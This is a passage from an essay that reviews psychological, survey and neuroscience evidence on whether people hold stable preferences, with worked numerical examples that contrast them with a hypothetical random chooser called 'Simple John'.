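When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, like those in the original experiment, 23 new participants reported 60 percent of the swaps but later identified only 29 percent of the ones they had not reported. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some of the original participants may have forgotten which one they chose. The new swaps also happened on a screen instead of through a card trick, and people suspect a computer of making a mistake more readily than they doubt a photograph someone has just handed them. The computer version also included eight swaps per person, compared with three in the original,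 which gave people more opportunity to become suspicious. The figure of 87 percent probably overstates how many people were fooled, but nobody knows by how much.

A fluent explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose something, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn values from what people say. The problem is much the same whether or not those who kept quiet had noticed the change. Any who had noticed made up reasons to be polite or to get on with the task, and any who hadn't sincerely gave reasons for a choice they never made. An observer would have the same difficulty with John if his generator picked only his activities and left him to explain them.

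### Liking what one has chosen

If people adopt a swapped choice as their own, they should choose the same way next time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies which found that people came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) could still detect shifted political opinions a week later, and the shift was larger when people had argued for the false answer. Grassi and colleagues cite studies on both sides and suspect that forgetting and ordinary changes of mind explain much of the effect.

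Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that this pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, as long as the ratings were noisy.

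Suppose a woman likes one poster at 6 points and another at 4, but each rating she gives is a point too high or too low, with equal chances. One time in four, she will rate both at 5. The experimenter concludes that she likes them equally and lets her take one home. She takes the poster she really prefers three times in four. When she rates them again, the better poster gets 6 on average and the other gets 4, so the chosen poster leads by

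0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 point

Her choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed, so choosing the item only seems to have caused its one-point gain on the other. Simple John would show no such gain, because his choice would carry no information about his next rating. The false effect therefore appears only when there is a real preference as well as noise.

Chen and Risen proposed a simple control, in which people rate the objects twice before they choose. The choice can't have influenced the second rating, so any lead the chosen object has in that rating comes from noise. They found a lead in this group too, which cast doubt on fifty years of experiments. But Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had removed this error, and found that choosing did change people's ratings, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Other researchers have had people choose without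 seeing which option was which, so that the choice couldn't reveal their preferences. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) found that people still liked holiday destinations more after "choosing" them this way.

Swapping photographs provides a similar control, because people initially chose the other face. If they later pick the face they rejected more often after a swap than without one, the false feedback must have had some influence, if only by confusing their memory. An arbitrary event can thus create a small preference that lasts for a while. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations will often determine which of two posters someone picks if she likes them about equally, but will seldom make her prefer one she dislikes.

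### Seminarians and guards

Writers who doubt that people have stable values often cite two older experiments on how situations affect behaviour. In the first, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 trainee priests and ministers at Princeton to another building to give a short talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The experimenters had told some students that they had plenty of time and others that they were late. Five of the 8 with time to spare offered help, as did 10 of the 22 in a moderate hurry and 1 of the 10 who were late.

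The groups were small, but a split as uneven as 5 in 8 against 1 in 10 would arise only about 4 percent of the time if hurry made no difference. It is harder to tell what the hurried students valued. Somebody was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson thought some were torn between helping the man and not letting the experimenter down. Others may not have stopped to consider whether he needed help. We would expect people who care about several things to stop less often when stopping would make them late, whereas hurry would not have affected John's generator. The experiment gives more reason to doubt judgements of character based on one afternoon than to doubt that people have values.

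Of those talking about the parable, 53 percent offered help, compared with 29 percent of those with another topic. The difference was not statistically significant, but as Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975, that does not show that the parable made no difference.

The Stanford Prison Experiment is much weaker evidence. In 1971, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues randomly assigned male students to play guards or prisoners in a Stanford basement. They planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become cruel and some prisoners were in distress. Zimbardo concluded that the situation had overwhelmed ordinary people's values.

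Thibault Le Texier searched the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of prison they wanted and had supplied much of the harsh routine. In one recording, the student who acted as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo defended his conclusions and denied that the guards had been given detailed instructions on how to behave. But if the experimenters asked for harshness, the guards' cruelty may show how far people will go to help with a study they think worthwhile. The study also had no comparison group without such encouragement. A situation that overrode everyone's values would not explain why the guards differed a good deal from one another and why some treated the prisoners kindly.

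### What is hard to change

Even in the original data, an arbitrary number has limited influence. Students in the highest fifth presumably had numbers mostly in the eighties and nineties, yet they offered an average of only $28 for the ordinary wine. If a price lies outside the range that someone finds acceptable, the decision is easy and the number doesn't affect it.

People also notice swaps more often when the options differ more. In the experiment with faces, Grassi and colleagues found that people reported fewer swaps when the two women were about equally attractive. With both faces and colour photographs, people who felt surer of their choice reported swaps more often. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85 percent of the swaps. In another, people answered questions about their own misbehaviour, such as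 cheating in an exam, and detected almost every altered answer. Offering a chance to win a voucher made no clear difference, perhaps because the participants were already trying hard.

People are also more likely to notice changes to opinions they hold strongly, and even in the moral survey, 31 percent of participants caught both reversals. An observer could therefore ask the same question with different starting numbers and in different words, and rely most on the answers that stay the same. The business students' price for the wine would still be uncertain by a factor of three, but almost all of them would want the better bottle if both cost the same.

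## Surveys that return to the same people

Values should last for years, but most laboratory experiments end within an hour or two. In panel surveys, researchers ask the same people the same questions again after months or years. The political scientist Philip Converse used one of these surveys to make a claim about American voters that resembles the story of John.

### Thirteen people in twenty

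In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same sample of Americans about eight political issues. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical issue about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

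Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If the shifts in their answers had been changes of mind, they would have accumulated, and the 1956 answers would have predicted less well. Smith (1981), who reviews this research in *Nonattitudes*, adds that the overall shares for and against hardly moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel those in the other almost exactly.

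Converse proposed a "black and white" model with two groups of people. One group has a fixed opinion, and the other answers as if by tossing a coin. Suppose that 300 people in 1,000 have a fixed opinion, half of them on each side, and the other 700 toss a coin. In any two interviews, the 300 will give the same answer twice, and so will about 350 of the coin-tossers by chance, for a total of 650. The correlation between the two interviews is 0.30, the share of people with fixed opinions, and it stays at 0.30 however many years pass. If instead all 1,000 have real opinions and 35 percent change sides every two years, the correlation over two years is again 0.30, but over four years it falls to 0.30², or 0.09.

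The model also implies different correlations between the second and third answers for people who switched sides between the first two interviews and people who didn't. In the example, the 350 who switched are all coin-tossers, so their second answer won't help to predict their third. The 650 who didn't switch include the 300 with fixed opinions, so the correlation among them is 300/650, or 0.46. For the real question about power and housing, Converse calculated that the two correlations should be 0 and 0.47, and the observed values were 0.004 and 0.49.

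The other questions fitted less well, and Converse thought that a small third group had really changed their minds on those. He estimated that fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on power and housing, and that none of the eight issues had a clear majority with real opinions. The people with opinions differed from issue to issue, so someone could answer like simple John about housing but not about schools. Still, the number of people without a stable opinion on any of the eight issues was more than five times what chance would produce.

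Someone exactly torn between two answers would also answer as if tossing a coin. Converse thought it absurd that a question would leave some people certain and everyone else perfectly balanced, with nobody leaning slightly. He expected making the statement easier or harder to agree with to tip people who were torn, while people with no opinion would go on answering at random. This test is much like offering money to John and to the man who is indifferent between sleep, flowers and cats, but Converse assumed the result without testing it.

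Other surveys support his suspicion that people offer opinions they don't have. Smith describes a 1956 study of adults in an Illinois town, in which between 14 and 47 percent of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. When interviewers in 1978 asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 22.4 percent answered "don't know" if the interviewers mentioned that option, compared with 4.7 percent if they didn't. Ignorance of the facts is weaker evidence that people lack opinions, since the quarter of Americans who didn't know whether the federal budget was balanced could still have wanted it to be.

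### Vague questions and mixed feelings

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, objected that a person's answer can vary from one interview to the next while the attitude behind it stays the same. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, turned a similar objection into a statistical model and attributed the inconsistency to vague questions. For example, someone with settled views about private business may think of power stations in one interview and of housing for the poor in the next. When Achen estimated the errors due to vagueness and removed them from Converse's data, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

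Two very different accounts can fit the same answers. Suppose all 1,000 people in the example have a lasting opinion, but vague wording leads each of them to give the wrong answer 22.6 percent of the time. The table compares this population with the other two.

| | 300 fixed, 700 toss a coin | All fixed, 22.6% wrong answers | All real, 35% change sides each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews running | 65% | 65% | 65% |
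| Correlation over two years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation over four years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Second and third answers, people who had switched | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Second and third answers, people who had not | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% | 27% |

Converse's figures are therefore good evidence against frequent changes of mind, but they fit people who answer at random no better than people with real opinions who often answer wrongly. As with the annotators who compared chatbot answers, three rounds can't distinguish the two groups, and a fourth would show only a small difference between them.

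If inconsistent answers come from people without opinions, some kinds of people should be much less consistent than others. Achen found only slight differences in how well different people understood the questions. Converse, however, looked at people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same question on that issue were almost as stable as their party loyalty, which is hard to explain if the question's wording caused the inconsistency. Both findings may be right, because general traits such as education may poorly predict which issues someone has thought about.

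Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people have many conflicting considerations about an issue rather than a single opinion, and that they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a woman has seven reasons to support a policy and three to oppose it. If she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, she will support the policy 82 percent of the time and give the same answer in two interviews 70 percent of the time. She looks about as unstable as the people in Converse's survey. But unlike John's odds, hers come from what she knows and cares about, and they would change if she learned that one of her reasons was false.

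A person may also have a clear preference that depends on something the interviewer hasn't mentioned. A man might want the government to build more housing only if taxes don't go up, so his answer will depend on whether he expects them to rise. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* shows that such preferences can make answers vary over time and with the order of the questions. Two experiments confirmed the effect of order.

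### What averaging can and can't separate

If people have real leanings but answer single questions badly, their errors should cancel when researchers combine many questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad topic, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages became more stable as more questions were included, and could become almost as stable as party loyalty.

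Take the people who give the wrong answer 22.6 percent of the time, and suppose each of them leans the same way on all the questions about the economy. With k questions, the correlation between their averages in two interviews is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/k)

The correlation is 0.30 for one question, 0.68 for five, 0.81 for ten and 0.90 for twenty. If everyone answered every question by tossing a coin, it would be zero for any number of questions. We can therefore use averaging to distinguish a population with noisy attitudes from one with none.

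The correlation is less useful when the population is mixed. If 300 people have firm views on all ten questions and 700 toss a coin on all ten, the correlation is also 0.81. The observer then has to look at individual scores. Most coin-tossers will take the pro-government side on about five of the ten questions, whereas most people with noisy attitudes will take it on about two or eight.

Averaging can also hide real opinions. Suppose everyone has firm but unrelated views on three of the ten questions and answers the other seven at random. The correlation between surveys will stay at 0.30 however many such questions the researchers add. So when averaging raises stability, it shows that each person's answers to different questions have something in common.

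This common element might not be a value, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out and others tend to disagree. A group of weighted Johns with different odds of agreeing would also have stable averages. Researchers can guard against this by wording some statements in opposite directions. Achen noted that a liberal had to agree with one of the civil rights statements and disagree with the other, so a habit of agreeing was unlikely to explain his results.

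### Knowing what one's own side thinks

Party or ideology is harder to rule out as the common element. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found that the stability of people's opinions depends on whether they know which positions go together ideologically, for instance that people who favour lower taxes usually favour less regulation too. Coppock and Green (2022) report that Freeder, Lenz and Turney estimate that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold opinions that fit together in this way.

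Someone who knows what her side thinks can use that to answer a question she has never considered, and give the same answer two years later. Dias points out that hardly anyone has tested whether stable opinions are more principled, and that people may keep an opinion because their party's leaders share it. If so, the value behind her answer may be loyalty to her side, and a machine that learned her view on taxes would predict it wrongly once the leaders changed theirs.

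*Static stability and evolving constraint* uses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and finds surprisingly stable preferences in many policy areas, among politically unsophisticated people as well as sophisticated ones. This counts against the idea that unsophisticated people mostly answer at random. But the method, a form of factor analysis, relies on what answers to several questions have in common. Like averaging, it can find a lasting general leaning in people who waver on each particular policy.

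Research that Michigan State University reported in 2023 also suggests that identity matters more than general knowledge. People with a stronger ideological identity had more stable positions, while education and interest in politics made no significant difference. Stronger party loyalty predicted stability in the Netherlands but not in the United States.

### Changing sides within minutes

The newest evidence comes from *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026). In 53 surveys, people made a choice, usually between two candidates or policies described by a list of features, and then faced the same choice again a few questions later. On average, 23 percent changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had tossed a coin. In a 1948 panel that asked people twice, a month apart, how they would vote, between 11 and 33 percent changed their answer.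 So people seem to change their answers about as often after a few minutes as after a month, which is what we would expect if most changes come from chance and not from new opinions.

Jenke and King also tested whether better questions would make answers more stable. They rewrote four questions from a national election survey to remove known faults. Answers to two became slightly less stable and answers to the other two slightly more stable, but none of the differences was statistically significant. To test Zaller and Feldman's account, they put the same preliminary question before both versions of a choice, so that people would have similar considerations in mind each time. This made no clear difference either, although one preliminary question may have little influence on what people think of.

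They conclude that much of the instability comes from randomness in how people decide, and that neither missing preferences nor bad questions can explain most of it. They argue against missing preferences partly by noting that decades of surveys have found orderly patterns in public opinion, but this shows only that some people have opinions. Average instability would be 23 percent if 46 percent of people tossed a coin and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone had a preference but gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time. Their finding that instability barely falls among people who know their own preferences is better evidence, because it favours the view that everyone has a preference and sometimes answers wrongly.

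### How much risk people want

Political opinions may be an unfair test, since many people rarely think about politics, but everyone has to deal with risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people who had answered the same questions or done the same tasks about risk more than once. They estimated how reliable each kind of measure is, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

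| Measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| What people say they are like | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| How often they do risky things | Drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| What they do in a task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 |

The second figure summarises values that range from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Smoking is addictive, so people may keep doing it for reasons other than a taste for risk.

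People's descriptions of themselves were almost as stable as major personality traits. The correlation between earlier and later descriptions fell as more years separated them, as expected if people have a real attitude that changes slowly. The correlations for tasks were lower and fell less with time. Small, lasting differences between people, combined with a lot of noise, would produce that pattern.

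The measures disagree more than noise can explain. The average correlation between any two was only 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. If a self-description (reliability 0.61) and a lottery task (reliability 0.25) measured exactly the same attitude, their correlation should be about √(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39. People therefore seem to have several fairly lasting tendencies to do with risk, and "risk preference" may not be one thing that an observer could learn from any single measure.

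Averages over long periods can also conceal changes that have a cause. Goossens (2022), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, measured the risk aversion and patience of 2,266 people every day during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both changed from day to day along with hospital admissions, but their averages over longer periods looked stable. The output of John's generator would not have varied with hospital admissions, so at least some of this variation was not noise.

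### Who should get the kidney

Moral opinions should be among the most stable. Luttrell and Togans (2021) found that attitudes are more stable when people see them as moral, even after controlling for how certain, important and well informed those attitudes are, though the effect varies by topic. Researchers who want machines to make morally difficult decisions often collect people's moral opinions, but they nearly always ask each person only once.

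Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in details such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many elderly people depended on them. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of the 52 people, out of 82, who completed at least half the work.

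People made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 percent of the time on three hard pairs. Someone who tossed a coin at all 20 appearances of a pair would score about 59 percent, because one patient would usually be chosen slightly more often by chance. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Few of the changes were accidental clicks, since a message asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2 percent of the time.

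In one hard pair, 53 percent of answers favoured the first patient and 47 percent the second. Most of this split came from disagreement between people, since the average person made the same choice 86 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the totals might think that everyone was choosing at random.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to calculate how close each choice was. People were less consistent when the two patients came out nearly equal. On the hard pairs, the correlation between consistency and the gap between the patients was 0.43. The estimates included the repeated choices, so this test is less independent than the one with lotteries in Zurich, but repeats made up only a fifth of the choices. The weights also seemed to change from session to session. Some of that change may be chance, because the researchers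 estimated each session's weights from at most 60 choices.

People also change their answers to questions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8 to 20 percent of people reversed their judgment about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time which patient should receive a kidney, so that an algorithm is more likely to learn their deeply held views than their fleeting judgements. If someone favours the first patient 86 percent of the time, a single answer will be for the second patient 14 percent of the time, but the majority of three answers will be for the second patient only 5 percent of the time. If they favour the first patient 55 percent of the time, taking the majority of three answers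 only reduces the chance of a result for the second patient from 45 to 43 percent. The algorithm should then keep the number of answers for each patient instead of just the majority, as with annotators' votes.

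## Evidence from brains and response times

The people who chose between kidney patients were less consistent when the two patients came out nearly equal, as if they were weighing one against the other. If brains do weigh options, some cells should respond to what each option is worth, and close decisions should take longer than easy ones.

### Cells that follow the worth of juice

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices. They varied the amounts on offer, so they could work out an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two of apple, prefers four of apple to one of grape, and chooses each equally often when the offer is one of grape or three of apple, then a drop of grape is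 worth three of apple to that monkey.

They found three types of cell. *Offer value* cells tracked the value of one of the juices, whether or not the monkey chose it. *Chosen value* cells tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and *taste* cells signalled only which juice it chose. At the exchange rate above, the cells would signal the following, with values in drops of apple juice.

| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value cell for apple | Chosen value cell | Taste cell |
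|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | grape | 2 | 3 | grape |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | apple | 6 | 6 | apple |
| 2 grape or 2 apple | grape | 2 | 6 | grape |

Chosen value cells responded equally to six drops of apple juice and two of grape, as expected if they encode the value of different goods on one scale. Their activity did not depend on which side the juice was on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it, so they were not just preparing an eye movement.

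This experiment would not work on Simple John, because he would choose grape half the time whatever the amounts. He would have no exchange rate, so the experimenters would have no values to compare with the activity of his brain cells.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2007), the same researchers report that cells for one juice responded in the same way whatever the alternative was. Fixed values can't produce cyclic choices, so such cells would help explain why animals seldom choose in cycles. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report that brain scans show similar signals in people trading money against food or delay, and even in people making hypothetical decisions about rescuing others. They propose that computing values is the region's main function.

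### Other explanations for the same activity

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain usually chooses by calculating values, though they accept that it may do so when it has to. By "value" they mean a single number for what something is worth, on a scale that covers everything from oranges to free time. A very thirsty person, for example, picks an orange over a car without calculating such a number for either.

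Their main objection to the recordings is that many other things rise and fall with value. A monkey offered a lot of its favourite juice also pays more attention and moves more vigorously. Some cells may only signal which option is present. Suppose such a cell responds to three juices at three different rates unrelated to value. The rates can fall in six possible orders, one matching the monkey's ranking and one reversing it, so a third of these cells would seem to follow value by chance. With six options, only about one in 360 would. The objection is therefore stronger against experiments with few options than against those with many combinations of juice and amount.

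In an earlier experiment, cells responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the cells register the result of a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the cells adjust their range, so that the same firing rates can represent small values in one setting and large ones in another. They point out that the range of offer value cells did not depend on whether their juice was the preferred one, which is hard to explain if the cells only register which juice is better.

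Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that better recordings can't solve. Experimenters infer value from choices, so a cell whose activity matches the inferred value perfectly may represent value or merely the tendency to choose. To tell which, experimenters would need a case in which value and choice differ, and a way to identify it by measuring value independently of choice. Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether the signals add up like amounts of money. Two new pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one that promises 0.2. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

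They prefer the idea that people and animals learn directly what to do. In one version, a learner becomes more likely to repeat an act when the result is better than expected, and less likely when it is worse. If four acts yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the learner may end up always choosing the third. Its probabilities of choosing each act are then 0, 0, 1 and 0, and we can no longer tell from them that the fourth act was as good as the third or that the second was better than the first.

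An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, suggests that people sometimes learn like this. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Suppose the worse winning option pays a dollar one time in four, and the better losing option loses a dollar one time in four. On average, the first gains 25 cents and the second loses 25 cents. When people had to choose between these two kinds of option, they tended to take the one that lost money, presumably because they had got used to picking it. An observer who inferred values from that choice would conclude that they preferred losing money.

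### What happens when researchers interfere

Disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex changes choices, which suggests that these cells do more than accompany them. When Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off part of this region, the mice's choices between juices became more variable and their exchange rates changed erratically, which made the mice more like simple John. In monkeys, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* found that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison of two juices without changing the value of either. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite a study in which patients with damage to the region chose between foods in cycles more often than other people did.

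The evidence is mixed. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats still chose normally when the medial part of their orbitofrontal cortex was inactivated. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They suggest it represents how a task works, which helps to predict rewards, among other things. Values might also exist elsewhere in the brain, so evidence against this region's role is not necessarily evidence against values.

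Defenders of a common scale have answered the wider criticism too. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* separates values that guide a decision from values that guide learning, and says that this and other refinements help answer the objections. Other researchers have devised stricter tests. A monkey may be indifferent between a medium amount of juice and a gamble on a large or small amount. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* tests whether cells respond equally to two such options, more strongly to gambles the monkey prefers and less strongly to those it rejects. Cells are less likely to pass this test by accident, though it still uses the monkey's choices to decide which options are equal.

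*Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* addresses another weakness, the need to average over many choices. An animal's bid in an auction can show what a reward is worth to it on a single occasion. If the neurons' response rises and falls with the bids for the same amount of juice, some apparent noise must come from real changes in how much the animal wants it.

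*Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a systematic review, lists as unresolved whether choices always require one combined value. That question matters less for simple John than it may seem, because a preference requires only a ranking that explains choices. A monkey that gives up grape juice when it can get enough apple juice has such a ranking, whether its brain uses a single scale or several rules. The recordings and the interference experiments give good reason to think that brains respond to what is on offer and that this response affects the choice. They give much weaker support for a number in the brain that an AI could read off. Even that number would need interpreting, since a full record of behaviour can't determine which parts of that behaviour reflect a wish.

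### Habits that store no values

Even a brain that computes values may not use them for every act. A rat that has pressed a lever for food a few times will usually stop if the experimenter makes the food unpleasant. A rat with much more training often keeps pressing. Many researchers explain this by saying that the second rat has stored a high value for pressing and hasn't updated it. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) shows that repetition alone can produce the same behaviour.

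Their model has a goal-directed part, which learns what acts lead to and how good the results are, and a habit part, which stores no values. The habit part gives each act a strength H and updates it every time the animal acts:

- for the act it took, H becomes H + α × (1 − H)
- for every other act, H becomes H − α × H

Neither formula includes rewards. The number α sets how fast habits form. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, ten presses in a row raise H to 0.65 and thirty raise it to 0.96.

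Both parts influence what the animal does next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the rat presses whenever the habit's strength plus the food's value is above zero. The food's value is 1 at first and −0.8 after the experimenter spoils it. After ten presses the habit's strength is 0.65, so the total is 0.65 − 0.8 = −0.15 and the rat stops. After thirty presses the habit's strength is 0.96, so the total is 0.96 − 0.8 = 0.16 and the rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants.

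Miller and colleagues used computer simulations, not new animal experiments, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. The simulations show that these habits can form without stored values, but they don't prove that real habits lack them. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea on people by varying how often they performed an act separately from how much reward it earned. Acts performed more often became stronger habits, and this effect was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit.

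*Hierarchical Action Control* objects that habits seem to be more sensitive to results than Miller and colleagues' model implies. In one experiment, rats learned two sequences of actions that led to different rewards. When one reward lost its value, the rats performed the sequence leading to it less often, although the individual actions within it seemed habitual. So some of what looks like habit may still serve a goal, and the model can accommodate this only by assigning such sequences to its goal-directed part.

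The habit part alone would make simple John seem to have tastes. A bag starts with one ball each for flowers, sleep and cats. Every day John draws a ball, does the activity it stands for, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. The three activities start out equally likely, but each draw makes the same activity more likely the next day, so early luck has a lasting effect. In the long run, there is a 75 percent chance that one activity will take up more than half of his days. If that activity involved flowers, his neighbours would say he loved them, and his behaviour each year would seem to confirm it.

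Real habits usually start with a preference. The rat first pressed the lever because it wanted food, and a woman who always buys the same tea may have picked it because she liked it. A habit can preserve evidence of that old preference long after the person would choose something else if she thought about it. An observer who then treats the habit as a current preference will be wrong about her, but his mistake will be more reasonable than the same mistake about John.

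### Mistakes in learning that look like curiosity

People also choose options that seem worse than the alternative, even when they have no habit of doing so. Researchers often interpret this as exploration, since someone who tries a less promising restaurant may learn that it has improved. Charles Findling and colleagues (2019) tested another explanation, that people make small errors when they update their opinion of each option.

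Suppose a woman is playing two slot machines whose payouts drift over time. She expects 50 points from the first and 55 from the second. The first then pays 70, and she means to move her estimate 40 percent of the way towards that, to 58. Because her mental arithmetic is imprecise, she ends up at 48 and plays the second machine. She is choosing the machine she thinks is best, but she seems to be exploring to an observer who calculates that the first should now look better to her.

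Findling and colleagues fitted a model with two sources of randomness, one in each update and one in the choice itself. They could separate the two because a random choice doesn't affect what someone believes, whereas a learning error carries over to later choices until new payouts correct it. If the woman's estimate is 10 points too low, it will still be 6 points too low after she next plays that machine. From people's sequences of choices, the researchers estimated that learning errors accounted for more than half of the choices in which people seemed to pass up the better option. Brain activity and pupil size also varied with the estimated errors.

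Like the cognitive noise in risky choice, this randomness affects what the options seem to be worth. Unlike John, the woman wants points on every round, even when she picks the wrong machine.

Some random choice appears to be useful. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, people chose more randomly when payouts were more changeable, but they also learned more precisely. The study measures the loss from each kind of randomness on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 100 percent (the loss of an agent as random as John). *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* likewise found that adolescents and adults adjusted how randomly they chose and earned more as a result, although anxiety impaired the adjustment. A fixed generator would not adjust to the payouts. But *Expecting the unexpected* warns that exploration and noise are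 sometimes hard to tell apart, because researchers may use the same number, β in the Boltzmann choice rule, to represent either.

### What the time limit reveals

People usually take longer over close decisions. Hayden and Niv mention shoppers who spend more time choosing between brands of tuna than the price difference could be worth. Two people who make the same choices equally often may therefore differ in how quickly they choose.

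In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) prove that response times can reveal a preference that choice frequencies leave uncertain. They assume that how much better one option seems varies from one occasion to the next around a true average, and that people decide faster when the difference seems larger. They don't need to know how the variation is distributed. If, for every time limit, the person has chosen the first option at least as often as the second within that limit, then the first option must be worth at least as much to them on average.

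Suppose two drinkers each choose between coffee and tea on 100 mornings.

| Time limit | First drinker: coffee / tea | Second drinker: coffee / tea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 / 5 | 5 / 25 |
| 2 seconds | 45 / 20 | 25 / 35 |
| No limit | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |

The Boltzmann rule gives coffee the same lead over tea for both drinkers. The theorem implies that the first drinker prefers coffee, but supports no conclusion about the second, whose fast choices were mostly for tea. If coffee seems better by 1 point on 60 mornings out of 100 and tea by 3 points on the other 40, tea is worth more on average, because coffee's average lead is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

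The proof rests on a standard formula for an average. If D is how much better coffee seems on a given morning, then

average of D = ∫ [P(D > s) − P(D < −s)] ds, for s from 0 upwards

Because large differences lead to fast choices, P(D > s) is the share of mornings on which the person chooses coffee within some time limit, and P(D < −s) is the share on which they choose tea within the same limit. If coffee's share is at least as large as tea's for every time limit, the difference in brackets is never negative, so the average can't be negative either.

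If the variation is also symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. Suppose someone chooses coffee over water within 1.2 seconds in half of all rounds, and tea over water within 1.8 seconds in half of all rounds. The value of coffee to that person must then exceed the value of water by more than the value of tea does, so the person prefers coffee to tea. If the variation also has the same distribution for every pair, an observer can predict how often the person will choose coffee over tea. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that standard models of choice from economics and psychology always produce data that meet their basic condition, though real people may not follow those models.

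### How John would answer

Weighted John meets the condition without having a preference. If he picks flowers over sleep two times in three, and always answers after about a second, flowers will be ahead at every time limit. An observer applying the theorem would conclude that he prefers flowers. The theorem is valid, but its assumption that speed depends on how much better one option seems is false for John.

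His response times on several pairs might reveal that he chooses at random. Suppose again that his generator has odds of 60, 30 and 10, and draws again whenever it picks something that isn't on offer. Every draw takes time, so he will be slowest when both options are unlikely. The table compares his times with those the *drift-diffusion model* predicts for a person who chooses each option as often as he does, but by weighing them. In this model, a person's leaning moves at random between two barriers, with a pull towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches one of them. In both columns of times, the choice between flowers and sleep is set to 100.

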